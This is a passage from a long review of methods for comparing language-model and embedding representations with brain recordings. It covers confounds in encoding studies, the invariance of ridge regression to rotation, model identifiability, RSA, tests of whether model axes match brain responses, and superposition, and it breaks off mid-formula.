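Position and word rate (the number of words in a sentence or a stretch of speech) did about as well as static vectors on the passages. They rivalled full language models on the electrode recordings and beat them on the stories. They accounted for more than 98% of the variance explained by untrained GPT2-XL on every dataset. For trained GPT2-XL, they accounted for over 80% on the electrode recordings, nearly 100% on the stories and, with GloVe vectors included, over 85% on the passages. Adding GPT2-XL to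 these simpler features significantly improved predictions in only 3.4% of voxels, and the results were similar for three other language models.

On the passages, position and word rate accounted for about 55% of the variance that GloVe's static vectors explained, and adding GloVe to these two predictors significantly improved on them in only 7.6% of voxels. A good fit between word embeddings and brain responses to passages is therefore weak evidence of a match in meaning unless the researchers have controlled for position and word rate.

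The small datasets may make language models look worse than they are. One layer of GPT2-XL gives 1,600 numbers per sentence, and fitting that many weights to a few hundred noisy responses is much harder than fitting a handful for position and length. The 3.4% of voxels could be an underestimate. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that they looked only at regions selected because they respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

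### How far the criticism extends

An earlier version of the reanalysis, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, concluded that fragile methods and overlooked confounds "largely" drove the interesting connections in the three datasets. The published version takes more care to say that many studies avoid these errors. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets and found shuffled splits in only one.

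Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, had pressed for this kind of precision in a signed review of the earlier version. Nastase, who builds encoding models of people's responses to stories, called the criticism of shuffled splits "unequivocally correct", but worried that readers would take it as an indictment of the whole field. The three datasets are small and use rather odd materials. Caucheteux and King, who used contiguous splits in a study of 100 people, found that models that predict words better also fit the brain better. Failing to find this relationship in a dataset with five or ten people is therefore weak evidence against it in general. Hadidi and colleagues agree that results from elsewhere tend to be positive.

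Nastase also lists stricter tests that some researchers already use, such as predicting responses to a new story or to words that never occur in the training data. Others fit a regression on one person and test it on another, or restart the language model's context at the boundary between training and test data so that no test vector contains information from the training text.

Training also seems to matter. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and found that their fit to the brain tracked their knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning. Training doesn't change the length of a sentence, so length alone doesn't easily explain this. But training might change how a model represents length and position, making them easier for a regression to use, so the result would be more convincing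 if the regression already included those features.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, ran other controls on the 243 sentences. Because brain images with some 200,000 voxels might give a regression too many chances to find a match, Parra reduced each image to 50 numbers that kept 75–80% of the variance. The scores for intact models hardly changed. Parra also tested models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. These models resemble language models in design and training task, but their training data contains no sentences. They scored at most 0.03, compared with 0.23 for the worst model trained on text.

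The protein models are a good control for the idea that any large trained network would predict the responses equally well, but they can't rule out drift. Drift can improve a model's predictions only if the model gives similar vectors to sentences from the same passage. A model trained on English can do this because sentences in a passage share a topic, but a protein model can't, so it would fail even if drift were the whole explanation. Parra used five-fold cross-validation but does not say whether all the sentences from a passage were kept in the same fold.

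Removing the models' information about word order lowered their scores by as much as 0.4. Parra takes this as a sign that sentence structure matters, and it may well, but the drop could also be partly due to losing information about sentence length. The vectors that mark each word's position contain information about length even when averaged over the sentence, because longer sentences have later positions.

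### Does context add anything?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, examined what contextual vectors add if static ones explain most of the fit. They used a much larger dataset, in which 112 people listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They split the story into nine runs of about ten minutes and always tested on a run they had not used in training.

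They compared two layers of a multilingual version of BERT. Layer 0 has a vector for each word before the model uses any context, and layer 12 is the last and most contextual. In 46 of 416 brain areas in the English data, layer 12 explained variance that layer 0 did not. Layer 0 explained no additional variance in any area. This comparison is cleaner than one between two separately trained models, and it shows that context does help.

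But fastText's static vectors did as well as BERT's or better in all three languages. This doesn't contradict the comparison between layers, since fastText's vectors may be better than BERT's layer 0. The setup also limited how much context could help BERT, because the researchers gave it one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, from a book with fairly simple grammar.

The scores were low, with average correlations of no more than 0.04 in any large brain network. The best-predicted area was the primary auditory cortex, which responds to sound, so the rate of speech probably contributed to the predictions, even though the split rules out leakage from neighbouring moments.

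Context has a clearer advantage when participants look at pictures. *High-level visual representations in the human brain* compared a language model's vector for a picture's whole caption with the average of its vectors for the caption's separate words. The whole-caption vectors matched the brain data significantly better in every region tested. Participants saw the pictures, not the captions, so the length of a sentence on the screen can't explain the difference.

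### The same words in different roles

Ordinary sentences are a poor test of whether a model captures structure, because sentences that differ in structure usually differ in their words too. To separate the two, Fodor and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 sentences in six groups, with most words shared within each group. In some pairs, the people and things swap roles, as when a cameraman does something for a director in one sentence and the director does it for the cameraman in the other.

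Thirty people read each sentence four times in the scanner. The researchers used representational similarity analysis, controlling for differences in sentence length. Across all pairs of sentences, transformers matched the brain's language network no better than the average of static word vectors. Most of these pairs have few words in common, so the words alone are enough to tell the two sentences apart.

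The results were very different for the 918 pairs within groups:

| Model | Correlation with brain similarities |
|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | −0.20 |
| Transformers | −0.05 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.05 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.07 |

A sentence and its swapped version have almost the same average word vector, but brain responses to the two tended to differ more than responses to pairs in which one sentence only had an added phrase or a replaced word. This is why the correlation is negative. Context helped transformers do better, but their representations of swapped sentences were still too similar.

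Transformers may still carry information about who did what. People also rated the similarity of these sentences, and on the within-group pairs their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the transformers, 0.44 with the static average and 0.70 with the model with separate roles. A regression could also give more weight to the parts of a vector that reflect roles, which representational similarity analysis can't do. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against shared geometry for sentence structure than against shared information.

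Fodor and colleagues unexpectedly found that two long sentences produced similar brain responses even when their meanings differed, while two short ones did not. Controlling for the difference in length therefore did not remove the effect. Their main results held up when they also controlled for the length of the shorter sentence in each pair.

### Which single-concept experiments are affected

Of the earlier experiments, Li and colleagues' word retrieval is the most vulnerable to drift, because neighbouring words in their stories had nearly the same brain image. Gauthier and Ivanova compared seven kinds of sentence vector using the 384 sentences from the passages, so drift could also have affected their results if they trained and tested on sentences from the same passage. That might help explain why networks trained for quite different tasks did about equally well, since each network's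 vectors would only have had to show which sentences shared a topic.

Drift is a much smaller problem for the 60 nouns of Mitchell and colleagues and the 180 concepts of Pereira and colleagues, because both teams combined several showings of each word. As long as the order changes between showings, a word has different neighbours each time, and most of the drift it shares with them averages out. Drift also cannot explain why the 180-concept decoding model worked on sentences from separate scanning sessions.

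Split passages are not a problem for Ryskina and colleagues either, because they used responses to single concepts. Word length could still have affected their results, but not those of Xu and colleagues, whose participants saw only pictures.

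## How much a fitted linear map can hide

Even in an experiment with clean splits, no drift and no help from word length, two systems can fit each other well when their original dimensions have little in common. This is partly because the regression mixes and rescales the embeddings' dimensions to get the best fit before anyone compares them with the brain.

### Rotating the embedding

Take an encoding model for one voxel. Let E be the table of embeddings, with a row for each word and a column for each dimension, and let y be the voxel's responses to those words. Ridge regression gives the weights

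w = (E′E + λI)⁻¹E′y

Now rotate the embedding space. The rotated embeddings are EU, where U is a square table with U′U = UU′ = I, and each new dimension is a mixture of the old ones. Replacing E with EU gives the new weights

(U′E′EU + λI)⁻¹U′E′y = U′(E′E + λI)⁻¹UU′E′y = U′w

The first step works because λI equals U′(λI)U, so U can be factored out of the bracket. A new word with embedding e (written as a row) now has the embedding eU, and its predicted response is eUU′w = ew, as before. The penalty doesn't change, because the squared entries of U′w have the same sum as those of w. This holds for every λ, so cross-validation picks the same λ.

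Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, one for being alive and one for size. A horse is at (2, 1) and the voxel's weights are (3, 1), so the predicted response is 6 + 1 = 7. Rotating both by 45 degrees moves the horse to (2.12, −0.71) and the weights to (2.83, −1.41). The predicted response is still 7, and the squared weights still add up to 10, but each dimension now mixes being alive with size.

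An encoding score can't distinguish a model's own axes from a random rotation of them. This matters a lot for a claim that a particular unit in a network has a counterpart in the brain, but little for GloVe, whose individual dimensions seldom mean anything.

The score does depend on the embedding's geometry. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (Canatar, Feather and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for the error of ridge regression that depends on the model's features only through EE′, the table of dot products between the feature vectors of every pair of stimuli. Rotating the embedding leaves this table unchanged, but stretching one dimension changes it.

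The same argument works for decoding. If X holds the brain data and Z the embeddings, the weights are B = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′Z. Replacing Z with ZU, where U is orthogonal, turns B into BU, so the decoded vectors rotate with the real ones. This preserves the distances and cosine similarities between them, along with any pairwise, rank or top-k scores based on those measures.

Some common choices make the result only approximate:

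- Pereira and colleagues chose a separate penalty for each embedding dimension, and rotation changes what the dimensions are. (A separate penalty for each voxel in an encoding model does no harm, because the proof deals with one voxel at a time.)
- Researchers often rescale every embedding dimension to have the same variance, which stretches the space differently depending on the axes.
- Correlating two vectors involves subtracting each one's average entry, and this average changes with rotation. The effect is usually small, since it concerns only one direction out of 300.

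These choices can make a score depend slightly on the axes, but they weren't designed to test whether the axes match. Other measures were.

Concept directions remain meaningful after rotation. The direction for being alive rotates along with everything else, so the angle between it and a voxel's weights stays the same. A researcher can still check whether the weights point in that direction, but the penalty makes the weights unreliable.

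### What the penalty removes

Consider a single direction in the embedding space. Let s be the words' positions along it, and let d² be the sum of their squares. Without a penalty, the best weight for this direction is s′y/d². With a penalty, it is s′y/(d² + λ), so the penalty multiplies it by

d² / (d² + λ)

Any set of embeddings can be split into perpendicular directions along which the words' positions are uncorrelated, and ridge regression shrinks the weight along each direction by its own factor. In the earlier example with dog, cat, hammer and saw, both weights shrank by a fifth because d² was 4 for both voxels and λ was 1. With λ = 10, a direction with d² = 100 keeps 91% of its weight, one with d² = 10 keeps half, and one with d² = 1 keeps 9%.

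The value of d² depends on which words the researchers chose. Suppose 100 words have values of 1 or −1 for being alive, so d² = 100, but only 0.1 or −0.1 for being dangerous, so d² = 1. Suppose also that the two properties are independent, and that the small differences in danger change a voxel's response as much as the large differences between living things and tools. With λ = 10, the predictions include 91% of the effect of being alive and 9% of the effect of danger. On new words of the same kinds, without noise, the predictions would still have a good correlation of 0.77 with the real responses, even though they omit almost all of the effect of danger, which accounts for half of the variation in the voxel's response.

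Cross-validation would choose a much smaller λ with data this clean, but it often chooses a large one for real fMRI data because they are noisy. Making λ tiny doesn't solve the problem when there are more dimensions than words. Canatar and colleagues used almost no penalty, and their theory still predicts that a regression learns the directions with little spread last. Which model does better may therefore depend on the size of the training set.

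Properties that always occur together are a harder problem. Suppose 50 of the 100 words are furry animals, 50 are tools, and a voxel responds only to fur. Every living thing in this list has fur and no tool does, so the difference between being alive and having fur has d² = 0, and the regression can't determine which property the voxel responds to. If the embedding has a dimension for each, ridge regression gives them equal weights, because two equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. The model will predict the voxel's response well for a held-out word like "rabbit" but badly for "fish".

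Adding a few exceptions doesn't help much. If one of the 50 animals has no fur, d² for the difference rises to about 2, and with λ = 10 the regression keeps 17% of the difference. The fitted weights are roughly 0.39 for being alive and 0.56 for fur, while the correct weights are 0 and 1. Keeping half of the difference would take about five furless animals.

Pohl (2026) calls a response sensitive to a feature if it changes with the feature, and specific to the feature if it doesn't also reflect other things. In this set of words, the voxel in the example is sensitive to whether the thing named is alive, but not specific to it.

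### Picking the right model from twenty

Researchers often fit several models to the same data and call the one that scores best on held-out data the most brain-like. Checking whether this works requires data from a known source. Avitan and Golan (2025) used vision networks in place of people to produce such data in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*.

They started with 4.5 million real judgments about which of three THINGS pictures was the odd one out. For each of 20 networks, they fitted a linear map W from the network's features X to these judgments. The fitted similarities between pictures are

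S = (XW)(XW)′

and the most likely odd one out is the picture that isn't part of the most similar pair. People often disagree on this task, so the researchers added enough randomness to each network's choices to match human inconsistency. The best guess from other people's answers is right only 67.8% of the time.

Avitan and Golan then used each fitted network in turn to simulate human judgments. They refitted all 20 networks, including the one that had produced the judgments, from scratch to these simulated data and tested the refitted networks on new pictures. If the method works, the network that produced the judgments should predict them best.

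With a few thousand judgments for fitting, the true source ranked first less than 20% of the time, when chance is 5%. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 judgments and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. When the researchers added ten more networks, the rate levelled off at about 70%. The top-ranked network often differed from the source even in type. In the larger set, it had the same kind of training objective as the source 73.7% of the time and the same broad architecture (convolutional or transformer) 70.3% of the time.

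A version of CLIP repeatedly predicted other networks' judgments better than any other network did, including the one that had produced them. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second on average at predicting their own judgments. Differences in the number of features did not explain these errors, since reducing every network to 500 features didn't improve the results.

As the map becomes more flexible, the networks predict people's judgments better and become harder to tell apart. The table gives their accuracy on the real human judgments, where guessing would score 33%.

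| What the fitted map can do | Average accuracy of the 20 networks | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original features) | 43% | 17 points |
| Reweight each feature | 49% | 16 points |
| Mix the features into 30 new ones | 56% | 8 points |
| Mix all the features freely | 55% | 9 points |

Mixing the features raises the average by 12 points or more over the original features and roughly halves the gap between best and worst. It also makes the networks' geometries much more alike, because the map moves them all closer to the human one. In the simulations, networks whose geometry had changed most were harder to identify as the source. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which network is most like a person. It may not matter to someone who only wants to predict human judgments, since a wrongly identified network predicts them about as well.

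Avitan and Golan say that the severity of the problem for brain data "cannot be inferred" from these behavioural data. A brain scan gives thousands of numbers per picture, while a judgment gives one choice out of three, so models should be easier to tell apart with brain data. But brain experiments have far fewer trials and a lot of noise.

The logic still applies to brain studies, which also compare models by fitting a linear map to each one and ranking them by held-out accuracy. Avitan and Golan describe an earlier test by Han and colleagues, who used networks' activations in place of brain recordings. Regression identified most but not all of the source networks, even though the data had no noise and the true source was among the candidates. In a real experiment, the true source is the brain, so it is never among the candidate models.

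Avitan and Golan suggest choosing stimuli on which the models disagree, or restricting the map. Researchers disagree on how strict the map should be. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) points out that strict maps may be better at telling mechanisms apart but worse at predicting one individual's responses from another's, and that a good comparison must do both.

### Matching one region's relations to the others

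Another approach keeps the usual score and adds a second test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI responses from ten people who watched over 1,000 three-second videos. With ridge regression, the best models predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's brain did in almost every visual region, which left little room for improvement on this score.

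The standard is rather low because one person's fMRI data, used as a predictor, contain noise that a model's features don't. Averaging the data from the other nine people sets a substantially higher standard. A model that met even this standard might resemble the region only in part, so Höfling and colleagues looked at how each region relates to the rest of the visual system.

Researchers compared one person's responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, with another person's responses in V1, V2, V3 and so on. The similarities form a profile for V1, which was very consistent between people and different from the profiles of other regions. A model layer's similarities to these regions also form a profile. If the layer resembles V1, it should have a similar profile, matching V1 well and regions unlike V1 less well. A layer that matches every region about equally well may be a good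 general predictor, but it isn't a good model of V1 in particular.

Every model's profiles fell short of the match between two brains. The V-JEPA models, which learn from video, had the best overall scores but did poorly on most profiles. Requiring a good profile as well as a good score ruled out many models that had seemed equally brain-like.

The main profile results use representational similarity analysis (RSA), so they don't directly show what a fitted regression hides, though the researchers report regression results too. Two brains might also match partly because their data come from the same scanner and the same kind of tissue. Diffusion scans of 1,065 other people reduce this concern somewhat, because the profiles of six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, resembled the pattern of those regions' physical connections to other regions more than chance would predict. The study concerns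 vision, but researchers could apply the same test to word embeddings and the language regions.

### Two clocks

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that it is a logical mistake to infer a shared mechanism from successful prediction. A model that does what the brain does should have activity that correlates with brain data, but finding such a correlation doesn't establish that the model does what the brain does. Concluding that it does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

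Their illustration is a pair of clocks with identical faces, one run by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Each predicts the other perfectly, but opening one would teach you nothing about the other's mechanism. Different mechanisms can do the same job, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

They also find that researchers apply the inference from correlation to similarity selectively. If correlation implied that a network does what people do, a network that clearly does something else should not correlate. Image classifiers can mistake a panda for a gibbon after changes to the picture that no person would notice. Researchers tend to respond that the network needs different training or some extra mechanism, and they still treat its correlation with the brain as a sign of similarity.

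How strongly a good fit supports a shared mechanism depends on how often networks with different mechanisms also fit well. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a network shares some mechanism with the brain, and a 95% chance of a good fit if it does. A good fit raises the 20% to only 23% if networks with other mechanisms fit well 80% of the time, but to 70% if they fit well 10% of the time. When dozens of very different networks fit about equally well, as in the study by Höfling and colleagues, the rate is probably closer to 80% than to 10%.

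Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, are more optimistic about using neural networks to model the brain. They see networks as a language for stating theories precisely enough to test. This view is compatible with much of what Guest and Martin say, as long as researchers specify which features of the network are part of the theory.

The clock example is a much weaker objection to the claim that brains and language models share information than to the claim that they compute it in the same way. Both clocks represent the time, and someone who inferred this from their agreement would be right. An alignment researcher who hopes to find human concepts in a language model may not need the model to compute them as the brain does.

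### Is it only the number of dimensions?

A model might also fit well just because it has many varied features for the regression to combine. Elmoznino and Bonner found that vision networks with higher effective dimensionality predicted the visual cortex better. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along a network's perpendicular directions (not penalties, here), its effective dimensionality is

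(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4. If one direction has a variance of 100 and the other three each have a variance of 1, the value is 1.06, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

Schaeffer (2024) argues in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* that researchers who select models by regression score are mostly rediscovering the general properties of linear regression. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* makes the same case, and begins with an example in which the models that best predicted neural activity got key properties of the neural circuit wrong.

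But dimensionality alone can't be the whole explanation. Canatar and colleagues tested 32 vision networks on recordings of neurons in four visual areas and found that effective dimensionality did not correlate well with prediction error. Effective dimensionality measures only how a network's variance is spread over its directions, while in their theory the error also depends on how much of the neural response lies along each direction.

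The researchers separated the effect of spread from the effect of directions by calculating the error a trained network would have with an untrained network's spread, and the reverse. For responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the trained network's directions gave a low error with either spread. So training helped mainly by giving the network directions that match the neural responses, which supports claims of shared information better than a change in spread would.

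Evidence from language is similar. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* used a different measure, intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent ways a set of activations can vary, even along curved surfaces. Across the layers of six language models and three speech models, a layer's intrinsic dimension had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well that layer predicted fMRI responses to podcasts. The layers with the highest intrinsic dimension were usually the best predictors or within a layer or two of them, and also tended to contain the most information about meaning.

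The researchers then gave each word a random vector and expanded these vectors into features of higher and higher dimension. Predictions improved at first but levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04, while trained layers with a lower intrinsic dimension reached more than 0.1. High dimension alone is therefore not enough to predict the responses well, and the researchers think it is a by-product of learning rich features of language. However, the random features were a weak control because they contained no context and treated *doctor* and *nurse* as unrelated. A stronger control would keep the similarities between words and vary only the dimension.

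### Comparing without fitting

RSA doesn't fit a map, so a model can't do well on it just because the right information is somewhere in the embedding, if that part contributes little to the distances.

Fernandino and colleagues used it to study what kind of information is reflected in the similarities between brain responses to different concepts. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *The Stuff of Thought is the Stuff of Experience* summarises their 2022 study, in which people in a scanner read words for 524 concepts, including animals, tools, occupations and abstract ideas. The researchers compared the similarities in the brain with those from two taxonomic, two distributional and two experiential models. Taxonomic models use category membership, distributional models use the words that occur nearby in text, and experiential models use sensory, motor and emotional features.

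The three kinds of similarity can differ considerably. A plate is like a frisbee in shape and like a spatula in category, while the word "plate" appears in contexts similar to those of "table".

All six models matched the brain better than chance, and the two experiential ones matched it best. But the models also resemble one another, so the researchers calculated how well each one matched the brain after controlling for another. Suppose an experiential model correlates with the brain at 0.20, a text model correlates with it at 0.12, and the two models correlate with each other at 0.60. The text model's resemblance to the experiential model would account for all of its 0.12 (0.60 × 0.20), so its partial correlation with the brain is zero. The experiential model's partial correlation is still 0.16.

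In the real data, an experiential model called Exp48 predicted the similarities among brain responses above chance even after controlling for any of the other models, but none of the others did after controlling for Exp48. This suggests that text vectors match the brain's geometry only to the extent that they reflect what things are like to see, handle and feel.

This is a problem for the idea that brains and text-based models share a geometry of concepts. It is much less of a problem for the idea that they share information, because a text embedding might contain everything in Exp48 but give it too little weight in the distances, which a fitted regression could correct. The study dates from 2022, so it doesn't cover recent language models.

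*The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* reports a similar advantage for experiential models in a behavioural test called priming, in which seeing one word affects how quickly people respond to a related one. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories*, another fMRI study, reports more mixed results. Text-based models matched the brain's similarities in the left inferior frontal and anterior temporal cortex, while experiential models matched them further back in the temporal lobe and in the left precentral cortex, which is involved in movement. Both kinds of model matched the patterns for action words in the left frontal and temporal cortex, but only models with experiential features matched the patterns for object words in the left fusiform and angular gyri. Whether text vectors have the right geometry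 may therefore depend on the region and the kind of concept.

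## Matching the two systems axis by axis

Each unit of a language model is one of the numbers in its activations and forms one axis of the model's space. Rotating these axes makes little or no difference to ridge regression or representational similarity analysis (RSA), so neither method can show whether a single unit behaves like a single voxel or neuron. In a stricter test, researchers pair each voxel with one unit, rather than a mix of units, and measure how well the two agree over the same words or sentences. Then they rotate the model's axes and repeat the test. If the match gets worse, the original axes had something in common with the voxels that random axes lack.

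### Scoring a match without mixing

Suppose a model has two units, and a brain has two voxels that respond exactly as those units do. The last two columns show the model's units after a 45-degree rotation.

| Word | Unit 1 and voxel 1 | Unit 2 and voxel 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| hammer | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
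| saw | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Before the rotation, each voxel has a correlation of 1 with its own unit. Afterwards, a regression still predicts both voxels perfectly, because voxel 1 is 0.71 times the difference between the rotated units (first minus second) and voxel 2 is 0.71 times their sum. But no single rotated unit has a correlation above 0.71 with either voxel, so the average correlation over matched pairs falls from 1 to 0.71.

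Real models and brains seldom have the same number of units and voxels. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, dealt with this by letting a unit divide itself among several partners. Their soft-matching score is

s = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit i and voxel j, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of the matching that goes to that pair. With N units and M voxels, the shares of each unit must add up to 1/N and those of each voxel to 1/M. If N and M are equal, the best solution pairs them off one to one, and the score is the average correlation. With four units and two voxels, each voxel has to take two units' worth of partners, even if only one of the four resembles it.

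A simpler score, called semi-matching, pairs each voxel with its best-matching unit and ignores any units left over. This favours large models. Khosla and Williams give an example of two small networks with nothing in common and a larger network containing copies of both. Semi-matching scores the large network as a perfect match for each small one, while soft matching gives it 0.5.

### Convergent or arbitrary axes

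A basis is a set of axes. According to the convergent basis hypothesis, systems that learn from similar data end up with similar axes, though perhaps in a different order. According to the arbitrary basis hypothesis, they end up with the same space, but their axes point in unrelated directions. If the second hypothesis is right, a random rotation should not change how well the axes match on average, because the original axes matched no better than random ones.

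Khosla and Williams tested this in 2023 on networks that classify images. They applied a random rotation in steps, from no rotation to the full rotation, and computed the soft-matching score at each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whether the networks being compared differed in starting weights, design or training pictures. They also compared four networks with fMRI responses from four people who had viewed 1,000 pictures. Regression ranked the networks similarly in every visual pathway. Soft matching separated them more clearly, and gave all four networks their best scores in the pathway associated with recognising objects, the task they had been trained on.

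*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) seems to contradict this. It reports that image classifiers with different starting weights did not converge on one set of axes. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the match between their units, and except in the narrowest networks, trained pairs matched less well than untrained pairs. But Khosla and Williams tested whether a network's axes match better than random rotations of them, while Brown and colleagues tested whether they come close to a perfect match. Both studies can be right if the axes agree slightly.

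Brown and colleagues also found that a network's performance depends on its axes. When they rotated one layer at random, froze it and retrained the later layers, accuracy dropped considerably. The four words above show how this can happen. After each layer, many networks replace each unit's value with zero if it is negative. With the original axes, this step turns cat into (1, 0) and saw into (0, 0), but with the rotated axes it turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them.

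*Contravariance Theory* builds a theorem on this effect. Suppose a linear map converts one network's activations exactly into another's at two neighbouring layers, and a step like this separates those layers. Then every axis that the task uses in the first layer must match an axis in the other network. If the task can't be solved with fewer than 60 of a layer's 100 units, at least 60% of the axes match. Hard tasks should therefore produce shared axes, though real networks satisfy the conditions only approximately.

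*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025) offers some experimental support. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues trained 180 image classifiers either to match a reference network's axes or to avoid matching them, and those that matched classified more accurately. But the soft-matching score also depends on what information a network contains, so the networks trained to avoid a match may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

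Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the evidence to brains in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. They reported axes that were consistent across people, across networks, and between sensory brain areas and networks trained on the same sense. They did not test language models.

### Twelve language models and three comparisons

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) applies the rotation test to 12 language models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. It tests the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. No step in the residual stream replaces negative numbers one unit at a time, so the theorem above gives no reason to expect shared axes there.

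They used semi-matching, which pairs each target, such as a voxel, with the unit that correlates most strongly with it, positively or negatively, on one set of sentences or words. They then measured each pair's correlation on another set. They repeated this with ten random rotations of the model, applying each in ten steps. Semi-matching is biased towards large models, but this matters less here than in a ranking of models, because rotation doesn't change a model's number of units.

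There were three kinds of target:

- **Other language models.** The team compared a small model called Pythia-160M with the 11 others and with a copy of itself trained from different starting weights, using the 627 passage sentences from Pereira and colleagues.
- **Brain responses.** These came from nine people who had read some or all of the same sentences in the scanner. The team used voxels in the language network, kept the 273 per person whose responses were most repeatable, and held out whole passages for testing.
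- **Features with names.** Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a made-up word has the right ending, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a sentence puts a thing in the right category ("caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems"). The rest were people's ratings of 13,372 words for how strongly they involve each of six senses, and for how pleasant, exciting and controllable the things they name are.

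| Target | Average fall in correlation after a full random rotation | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 | 12 of 12 models |
| Word endings | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
| Ratings for the senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
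| Ratings for emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

Rotating the axes lowers the correlations by a small but very consistent amount, so the arbitrary basis hypothesis is probably wrong for these models. Between language models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with random ones. The two copies of Pythia-160M matched better than any other pair, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score by about as much as it lowered the others.

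The shared axes seem to come mostly from training. In five sizes of Pythia, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Before training, the original axes scored 0.003 higher than random ones, which could have been chance. After training, the gap was 0.014. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each weight's updates separately and so treats the original axes differently from other axes.

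De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent to find the rotation of the axes that gave the highest matching score on the training data, then scored it on the test data. This learned rotation beat the original axes for every model and every target. The researchers therefore call the original axes "partially canonical", which means they score better than random but well below what a rotation could achieve.

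### What "partially" means for the brain

For the brain data, a random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 on the larger set of sentences and from 0.071 to 0.052 on the smaller. So 83% and 73% of the match, respectively, did not depend on the model's own axes. A model has hundreds of axes or more, so even after a random rotation, one of them will usually correlate with a given voxel to some degree if the model contains the right information.

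With all the voxels in the language network, including the less repeatable ones, the team reported these correlations:

| Sentences | Random axes | Original axes | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| 243 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

By this measure, the original axes are about a third of the way from random to the best rotation found. The best possible rotation may score higher, since a few hundred noisy brain images are limited data for learning one.

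All of these correlations are low, partly because of noise. Even in the most repeatable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of 0.089 for the larger set and 0.131 for the smaller. Most participants had three sessions, and averaging those would let a perfect model reach correlations of about 0.48 and 0.56. The best-matched single units therefore reach about 13% or 14% of the highest possible correlation, and so explain roughly 2% of the repeatable variance. This is very far from a one-to-one correspondence, although there is no reason to expect one unit to explain a whole voxel.

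The result for the smaller set also depends on how matches are scored. When the team counted only positive correlations as matches, as Khosla and colleagues had, the advantage of the original axes became marginal. They trace this to the later layers of one model, GPT2-XL, where all the units vary together.

Sentence length and position could be a bigger problem, because holding out whole passages removes drift but not the effects of length and position. De Varda and colleagues don't report a control for either. If one unit in a model tracks sentence length and many voxels respond more to longer sentences, semi-matching can pair all those voxels with that unit. A rotation would spread the length information over many axes, and the score would fall even if no other unit had a counterpart in the brain. Repeating the test after removing length and position from both the activations and the brain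 data would show how much of the effect remains.

The comparison with named features has less of this problem, since many of its targets are ratings of single words. It shows that some units carry more information about features such as taste or pleasantness than a random axis would. But such a unit can also respond to many other things.

### More features than units

A language model probably has to keep track of far more features than it has units. It can do this by superposition, which gives each feature a direction in the space and lets the directions overlap. For example, three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An activation of (−0.5, 0.87) then indicates the second feature. If the second and third are both active, the total is (−1, 0), which no other combination produces. But if all three are active, they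 cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none are active. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at a time. In a model that uses superposition, each unit takes part in several features, so a vision model may have a unit that responds to parts of both cats and cars.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to undo this packing. It takes a list of activations y and computes

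ŷ = D · TopK(Ey)

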